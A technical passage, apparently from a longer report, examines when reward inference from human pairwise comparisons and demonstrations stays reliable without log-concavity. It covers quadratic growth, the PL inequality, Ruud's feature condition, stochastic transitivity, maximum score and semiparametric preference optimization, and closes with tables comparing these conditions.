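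Some biases don't resemble random noise. For example, no reward function that Ghosal and colleagues tried under the noisy-planner model came close to reproducing the behavior of extremely optimistic simulated people.

There is even less evidence for corrections and emergency stops. The same study simulated people who stop a robot partway through its plan, but its seven human participants gave only comparisons and demonstrations. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander study used human demonstrators but did not measure the curvature of the likelihood.

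### Which departures break log-concavity?

The table sorts the departures by their effect on the response function. "No single curve" means that the reward gap alone doesn't determine the choice probability.

| Departure | Evidence from people | Response function |
|---|---|---|
| More or less noise than assumed | Seven people, steadier in comparisons than in hard demonstrations | Log-concave |
| Normal instead of logistic noise | Sushi and election rankings, mixed up with unequal spread | Log-concave |
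| Mild, bell-shaped differences in taste | Hard to separate from noise in anonymous choices | Log-concave |
| Lapses and flips | Errors on obvious stimuli; uncertain rates for language model answers | Not log-concave at large gaps |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Large swings in repeated PRISM ratings | Not log-concave |
| Strongly opposed camps | Disagreement is common, but its cause is often unclear | Not log-concave |
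| Similar options compared more decisively | Arena votes between related models | No single curve |
| Answers that depend on wording | Ratings of equivalent harmful prompts | No single curve |
| Options the person overlooked | Simulations only | No single curve |
| Circular preferences | At most a small effect in Arena votes | No single curve |

The Bradley-Terry model is a good approximation for comparisons of language model answers when the language models are unrelated and fairly evenly matched. There is much less evidence about large reward gaps, where lapses would matter most. For rankings, the published comparison omits the heavy-tailed models whose fit could provide evidence against log-concavity. For demonstrations, even the approximate shape of the human process is unknown.

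A direct test of comparisons could combine existing methods. The experimenter could give people a known reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and ask each person the same questions many times, including some where one option is clearly better. Applying the upset rule to each person separately would keep disagreement between people from looking like heavy-tailed noise. But detecting a 5% flip rate in the earlier example takes about 3,800 comparisons from one person, while the seven participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study gave 175 in total.

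For demonstrations, the experimenter could put a person in the same situation under a series of known rewards and record how often they take a particular action. If the action becomes rarer and then more common as one reward parameter rises, the human process isn't log-concave in that parameter. The person in the earlier two-prize grid would fail this test.

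## What could replace log-concavity?

Hong and colleagues correctly suspected that assumptions weaker than log-concavity would lead to a similar bound on the error in the inferred reward. Such a bound holds if the average loss over all of a person's choices rises fast enough away from its minimum, whatever the shape of the likelihood for each choice. Other replacements give weaker guarantees. Some let the designer recover the direction of the reward weights or the order of the options, but not how much the options differ in reward. Others only narrow the reward to a set of possibilities.

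### Quadratic growth

The repaired proof of the error bound uses log-concavity only once, to show that the expected loss $L(\theta)$ at the true reward $\theta^*$ is well above its minimum if $\theta^*$ is far from the inferred reward $\tilde\theta$. A designer can assume this directly:

$$L(\theta)-L(\tilde\theta)\ \ge\ \frac c2\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

This condition is called quadratic growth. At $\theta=\theta^*$, the left side is at most $D$, the KL divergence at the true reward, so the squared error is again at most $2D/c$.

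Strong log-concavity implies quadratic growth, but not the other way round. The function $x^2+3\sin^2x$ is always at least $x^2$, so it grows quadratically from its minimum at zero, but it bends downward between about 0.96 and 2.19.

The two-prize grid from earlier is an example. People with $\theta=3$ and $\theta=7$ move up equally often, so if the true $\theta$ is 7, the loss has two lowest points with a hump between them. But if we measure the distance to the nearest lowest point, quadratic growth holds for all $\theta$ between 0 and 10, with $c$ about 0.11. If the model is slightly wrong, one of the two best fits is still close to the true reward, though we can't tell which from the data.

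Quadratic growth doesn't help a search find the lowest point. The function $x^2+10\sin^2x$ also stays above $x^2$, but it has a false minimum near 2.84, where its value is about 9 instead of 0. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality rules this out. It requires some $\mu>0$ such that

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\bigl(L(\theta)-L_{\min}\bigr)\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

The higher the loss, the steeper it has to be, so it can be level only at its minimum. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $M$, each step of gradient descent with step size $1/M$ multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most $1-\mu/M$.

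Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, rank these conditions by strength. Strong convexity implies the PL inequality, which implies quadratic growth with the same constant. (Their appendix gives a constant four times too large, as the function $\tfrac12x^2$ shows.) For convex functions, the PL inequality and quadratic growth are equivalent. Their results also cover logistic regression on any bounded region, even if some combinations of weights don't affect the fit. The losses of typical deep networks don't satisfy the PL inequality, because their gradients are zero at some points that are not minima.

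### Curvature near the solution, and steepness

If the loss is convex, curvature near the solution is enough for the usual bound. Suppose the curvature is at least $c$ within a distance $r$ of $\tilde\theta$. Then the loss rises by at least $cr^2/2$ from $\tilde\theta$ to the edge of this region and, being convex, keeps rising beyond it. So if $D$ is below $cr^2/2$, the true reward lies inside the region and the bound applies.

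For the person who answers at random one time in ten, the designer inferred a gap of 1.68. The curvature is at least 0.060 everywhere within 1 of that value, so the true gap must be in this range if $D$ is below 0.030. $D$ was 0.0064, which puts the true gap within 0.46 of 1.68, and the true gap is in fact 2. The designer still needs outside information about $D$, but doesn't have to limit the rewards in advance. If the loss isn't convex, the designer must also rule out distant rewards that fit almost as well.

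A response function that is steep enough gives a bound without any condition on the shape of the loss. Suppose the slope of $F$ is at least $m$ over the range of possible gaps. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between two choice probabilities is at most half their KL divergence. The best fit is at least as close to the person's actual choices as the true reward is, so its average divergence from them is at most $D$. Combining the two differences with the triangle inequality shows that the predictions at the inferred and true rewards have an average squared difference of at most $2D$. Dividing by the squared slope gives

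$$\text{average squared error in the gaps}\ \le\ \frac{2D}{m^2}.$$

If the best fit reproduces the person's choices exactly, the bound improves to $D/(2m^2)$. For the same random answerer, this bound is 0.29, while log-concavity gives 0.12 and the actual squared error is 0.10.

The steepness bound is looser, but it covers more models, including those with Cauchy noise and those that allow for flips. It also covers neural reward models, because the argument makes no assumption about how gaps depend on the weights. But the average is only over the pairs people compare, and the bound applies only if training finds the best fit.

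A designer with one or two reward parameters can check quadratic growth by computing the loss on a grid. Hong and colleagues considered only 64 values of the reward parameter in their gridworlds, so they could have computed the largest valid $c$ directly. With many parameters, a grid is infeasible, and measuring curvature at the solution does not rule out a distant parameter value with nearly the same loss.

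### Why a single peak per answer isn't enough

Log-concavity also has weaker relatives that describe the likelihood of each answer. A function $f$ is quasi-concave if

$$f(tx+(1-t)y)\ \ge\ \min\bigl(f(x),f(y)\bigr)$$

for all $x$ and $y$ and all $t$ between 0 and 1. In one dimension, this means that it never rises again after it has fallen. Between log-concave and quasi-concave functions lies the $s$-concave family. For negative $s$, a positive function $f$ is $s$-concave if $f^s$ is convex. The condition approaches log-concavity as $s$ rises to zero and quasi-concavity as $s$ falls to minus infinity.

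The Student t density with $n$ degrees of freedom belongs to this family. It is proportional to $(1+x^2/n)^{-(n+1)/2}$, and raising it to the power $s=-1/(n+1)$ gives a multiple of $\sqrt{1+x^2/n}$, which is convex. For the Cauchy density ($n=1$), $s$ is $-1/2$. Similarly, if $F$ is the Cauchy response function, $1/F$ is convex even though $\ln F$ isn't concave.

These shapes are easy to check for a single answer, but they don't survive multiplication. Suppose two ratings of an option are 5 and $-5$, each with Cauchy noise. The likelihood of a reward $\theta$ is proportional to

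$$\frac{1}{\bigl(1+(\theta-5)^2\bigr)\bigl(1+(\theta+5)^2\bigr)}=\frac{1}{\theta^4-48\,\theta^2+676}.$$

The denominator is smallest when $\theta^2=24$, so the likelihood has peaks at about 4.9 and $-4.9$, each 6.76 times as high as the value at zero. Although each factor has a single peak, the product has two whenever two such ratings are more than 2 apart. A third rating of 0 adds a third peak, at zero, about 3.5 times as high as the other two.

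Log-concavity survives multiplication because the logarithms add. No similar rule holds for quasi-concave functions, or for $s$-concave functions with negative $s$.

A large data set can have a well-behaved likelihood even when the likelihood of each answer is not log-concave. If ratings have Cauchy noise around a true reward of zero, the expected loss at an estimate $\theta$ exceeds its minimum by $\ln(1+\theta^2/4)$. This function's only local minimum is at the true reward, although it bends downward where $|\theta| > 2$. For estimates within 10 of the true reward, it has quadratic growth with $c$ about 0.065. Because the error bound depends on the shape of the average loss, a designer with thousands of ratings can use it even with a noise model whose likelihood has several peaks for three ratings.

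### When the features do the work

If rewards are a weighted sum of features, the right features can make up for the wrong response function. The economist Paul Ruud gave conditions in 1983 under which logistic regression recovers the direction of the true weights even when the noise isn't logistic. The main condition concerns the features. Let $x$ be the difference between two options' features and $V=\theta^*\cdot x$ the true reward gap. Ruud's condition is that the average of $x$ among comparisons with the same gap is a linear function of the gap:

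$$\mathbb E[x\mid V]=aV+b.$$

The noise may depend on the features only through $V$.

To see why this works, suppose the order of the two options is random, so that $b=0$. Let $\Pi(V)$ be the share of people who pick the first option at gap $V$. The designer fits the Bradley-Terry model and tries the weights $c\,\theta^*$ for some number $c$. The average slope of the log-likelihood there is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\Pi(V)-\sigma(cV))\,x\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[(\Pi(V)-\sigma(cV))\,V\bigr]\,a.$$

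The log-likelihood is level in every direction when a single number is zero, however many features there are. At $c=0$ that number is positive, because people pick the better option more than half the time. For large $c$ it is negative, because the model then predicts more consistency than people show, so it is zero at some positive $c$ in between. Because the log-likelihood is concave, this level point is its maximum.

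Ruud assumed that a suitable $c$ exists but didn't show that it is positive. A value of zero would erase every preference from the estimate, and a negative value would reverse them all. *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (Chang, Park and Yan, 2026) proves that a positive $c$ exists for any smooth assumed response function with $F$ and $1-F$ strictly log-concave. The proof also requires that people are evenly split at a gap of zero and that at least one relevant feature varies continuously over the whole number line.

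This result doesn't weaken as the way people choose moves further from the model. If someone answers at random 10% of the time and the true gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, all the weights come out about 21% too small, but their ratios are exactly right, so the designer's ranking is also correct.

Ruud's condition holds if the features have an elliptical distribution, such as a multivariate normal. It fails in the earlier example of the dishes, where a 10% rate of flipped choices led the designer to rank half the pairs wrongly. In that example, the average lead in color was 0.03 when the lead in flavor was 0.03, but zero when the lead in flavor was 1. If the leads had been normally distributed, the same flips would only have shrunk the weights.

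Disagreement between people can break the other requirement. In the example of accuracy and brevity, the features were normally distributed, but the Bradley-Terry fit still gave brevity too much weight because people's deviations from the average reward depended on the features, not only on the gap in average reward.

For a reward model, the relevant features are the inputs to its last layer, with the earlier layers fixed. These features might nearly satisfy the condition if many small influences make them roughly normally distributed. Features that record whether an answer refuses the request or contains code probably won't. When there are many features, a random direction usually nearly satisfies the condition, but the direction people care about isn't random.

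Chang and colleagues mention a remedy from Ruud's later work, which weights each observation by a normal density divided by the estimated density of its features. This is practical for a handful of continuous features, but estimating a density over thousands would take far too much data.

The designer can partly check the condition by sorting the comparisons by fitted gap and plotting the average of each feature against that gap. If all the assumptions hold, the fitted direction is the true one and every plot is a straight line. A clearly curved plot therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but straight plots don't prove that all of them are true.

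The way developers build pairs can also make the Bradley-Terry model exact. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this happens when the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. Suppose a strong generator writes answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, while a weak generator writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. If developers always label the strong generator's answer as preferred, the odds that A is preferred to B are $(0.6/0.2)/(0.4/0.8)=6$, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. But this reward measures how typical an answer is of the strong generator, which may not be what people value.

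### Keeping only the order

A designer who only wants to rank options can drop the response function altogether. The weakest useful assumption is weak stochastic transitivity. If most choices favor A over B and most favor B over C, then most favor A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that a better option does at least as well against every opponent. If A ranks above B, then for every option C,

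$$P(A\text{ over }C)\ \ge\ P(B\text{ over }C).$$

Any model with one increasing response function satisfies both, including models with Cauchy noise or a constant flip rate below one half.

Strong transitivity also allows choices that no single response function can produce. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8, so under a single response function the utility gap between 1 and 2 must be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both makes the gap between 1 and 3 larger than the gap between 2 and 4, so car 1 should beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in 7/8 of comparisons, while car 2 beats car 4 in all of them. People would choose like this if they always took the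 car with much better fuel economy and otherwise went by comfort.

Shah and colleagues quote an earlier experimental study that rejected every response function tested but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". The Arena votes from the previous section give some reason to doubt this, because Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative more often (64.7%) than the two models' results against shared opponents implied (60.3%). Strong transitivity would require the 70B model to beat an unrelated model slightly weaker than the smaller Llama at least 64.7% of the time, but it would probably win only about 60% of the time.

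Designers can test these assumptions on repeated comparisons:

- Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, test whether any rewards fit the data under a given response function. With $n$ options and $k$ comparisons of every pair, the smallest detectable departure shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nk}$.
- Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, look for cyclical preferences that no reward scale can explain, and report substantial cycles in real data.
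- *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) tests the weakest assumption. The theory behind existing tests assumes that no pair is evenly split.

Shah and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair of $n$ options, strong transitivity is enough for the average squared error in the estimated choice probabilities to shrink like $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is about as fast as in the Bradley-Terry model. But their best estimator may have to search through all possible rankings, and the faster methods they analyzed are less accurate in the worst case. Assuming only weak transitivity does not reduce the worst-case error much below what a designer could achieve with no assumption.

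Much more precision is lost if some pairs are never compared. Suppose people compare A with B and C with B, but never A with C, and that A and C each beat B 80% of the time. If the same strictly increasing response function applies to every pair, A and C must be equally good. Under strong transitivity, A could beat C anywhere between 20% and 80% of the time, and more comparisons with B wouldn't narrow that range.

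*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) proves that for many comparison graphs, this worst-case error does not approach zero however much data is collected. These graphs include chains, stars (where people compare each option only with one central option), and pairs of groups where people compare every pair within each group but only a few pairs across the two. For a star with ten options, the worst-case average squared error in the choice probabilities is at least 0.18 even with unlimited data, while guessing 50% for every pair gives an error of at most 0.225. Under a Bradley-Terry model, enough comparisons on any connected graph are sufficient to estimate all the choice probabilities accurately.

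Assigning options to places in the comparison graph at random helps for some graphs. It even works for two large groups with no comparisons between them. A random split makes the groups similar, so the best options in each are probably about equally good. Stars and chains remain a problem because most of their options are compared with only one or two others.

### Maximum score

Manski's maximum score estimator uses features but assumes even less about choices. Like the sign estimator, it picks the weights that agree with the most recorded choices. The response function can differ from pair to pair, as long as people pick the better option more than half the time. Votes may be more decisive when the options are similar, and flip rates may vary as long as they stay below one half. In the dishes example, the estimator ranks every pair correctly.

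The estimator uses only whether the choice probability for each pair is above or below 50%. With linear rewards and varied enough features, this determines the direction of the weights. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that it doesn't determine a flexible reward function, because many such functions rank every pair the same way. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but only the first set makes a coin flip between A and C better than getting B for certain.

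Like the sign estimator, maximum score needs eight times as many comparisons to halve its error. In 1992, Joel Horowitz replaced the jumps in its objective with a smooth curve. If the response functions are smooth enough, the error shrinks like $n^{-2/5}$ or faster, so halving it takes at most about 5.7 times as many comparisons. The smoothed objective can still have false peaks.

### Learning the response function from the data

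A designer can assume that the same unknown curve relates reward gaps to choice probabilities for every pair. This assumption is weaker than choosing a particular curve but stronger than assuming none. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two reward gaps are equal, whatever the curve. Because gaps add, the gap between A and C is twice as large, and the share of choices for A over C gives the curve's height at that doubled gap. With enough overlapping comparisons, this method determines the gaps up to their units.

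Kallus uses this idea to train language models. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward that stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original model. Since the limit on divergence settles how far the policy moves, the units of reward don't matter. Kallus proposes three methods:

- One alternates between fitting the best increasing curve to the choices and improving the policy. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate.
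- Another estimates the curve by local averaging, in a way that makes small errors in the curve matter little. For simple classes of policies, its error shrinks almost like $n^{-1/2}$.
- The last compares pairs with other pairs. It looks for rewards under which pairs where people picked the first answer have larger gaps than pairs where they picked the second, so it never estimates the curve.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus used the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, which resembles pooling the choices of two opposed groups. The benchmark was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. With no shift, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO got worse, while the local-averaging method did best throughout.

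A small experiment with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but the method that compares pairs with pairs was the most stable. A reward model and an artificial response function generated the choices, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would handle real people's choices. None of the methods has a concave objective for such models, so training may not find the best fit, as the guarantees assume it does.

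*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating rewards. Its algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, has people compare batches of behavior from the old and new policies, and takes a majority vote. It moves the policy in that direction if the new policy won, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The response function can be unknown, but it must be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero.

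The algorithm approaches a policy that no small change noticeably improves, but that policy may not be the best one. People must also judge the average reward of a batch. With small batches, a policy that usually wins by a little but sometimes fails badly could win the vote despite a lower average reward. Zhang and Ying show that this problem shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, they acknowledge that people may not judge large batches accurately.

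### Reporting more than one answer

If more than one reward fits the data, the designer can report all of them. For example, suppose a person picks A 84.3% of the time and the designer knows only that the flip rate is between 0 and 10%. The reward gap is then between 1.68 and 2.56. If the flip rate could be as high as 15.7%, the range has no upper limit, because an infinite gap would also fit. With limited data, the range must be wider to allow for sampling error.

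A Bayesian designer can report the full posterior, including all its peaks. This shows which rewards are more plausible, although in directions where the likelihood is flat, their relative plausibility depends only on the prior. A random walk that samples the posterior can get stuck near one peak. The designer should therefore start several walks from different places and check that they agree, although they can still easily miss a narrow peak.

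A set of rewards can still be enough to choose an action. In the two-prize grid, the designer knows that one prize is worth about 7 and the other about 3, but not which is which. A program that reports one best fit would recommend a prize that could be worth either 7 or 3. The alternative is worth 6 in both cases, so it is never more than 1 below the best option, and it beats either prize on average if the two cases are equally likely. If the designer can let the person choose between the prizes, the person gets 7 in both cases.

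The ambiguity does no harm when every reward in the set recommends the same action. The equivalence classes that Skalse and Abate use are sets of this kind, as long as the environment stays the same. But if people may have unknown defaults toward some options, every possible reward fits the choices, and protecting against the worst case would mean ignoring the choices.

Robust choice also depends on the right reward being in the set. If the designer allows for flips but not for options the person overlooked, every reward in the set may be wrong.

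### The candidates compared

| Condition | What it secures | What it gives up | Can the designer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong log-concavity of the assumed model | No false peaks; error bound | Discounting of contradictory answers | Yes, from the formula and the range of rewards |
| Quadratic growth | The same error bound | Protection from false peaks | With few parameters |
| PL inequality | Error bound; no false peaks | A unique answer | With few parameters; fails for typical deep networks |
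| Minimum slope of the response function | A looser bound on the compared gaps | Protection from false peaks | Yes, if the range of gaps is known |
| Quasi-concavity or $s$-concavity | One peak per answer | One peak for the whole data set | Yes, but it helps little |
| Ruud's condition | Direction of the weights | Size of the gaps | Partly, by plotting features against fitted gaps |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Order of the options, if people compare enough pairs | Size of the gaps; inference through missing pairs | By testing repeated comparisons |
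| Better option wins a majority (maximum score) | Direction of linear weights | Size of the gaps; easy computation | Only if the better option is known |
| One unknown response function | Gaps up to their units | Concavity; some accuracy | By testing whether gaps add up |
| A set of rewards or a full posterior | An honest range of answers | A single answer | Only in part, since the truth may lie outside the set |
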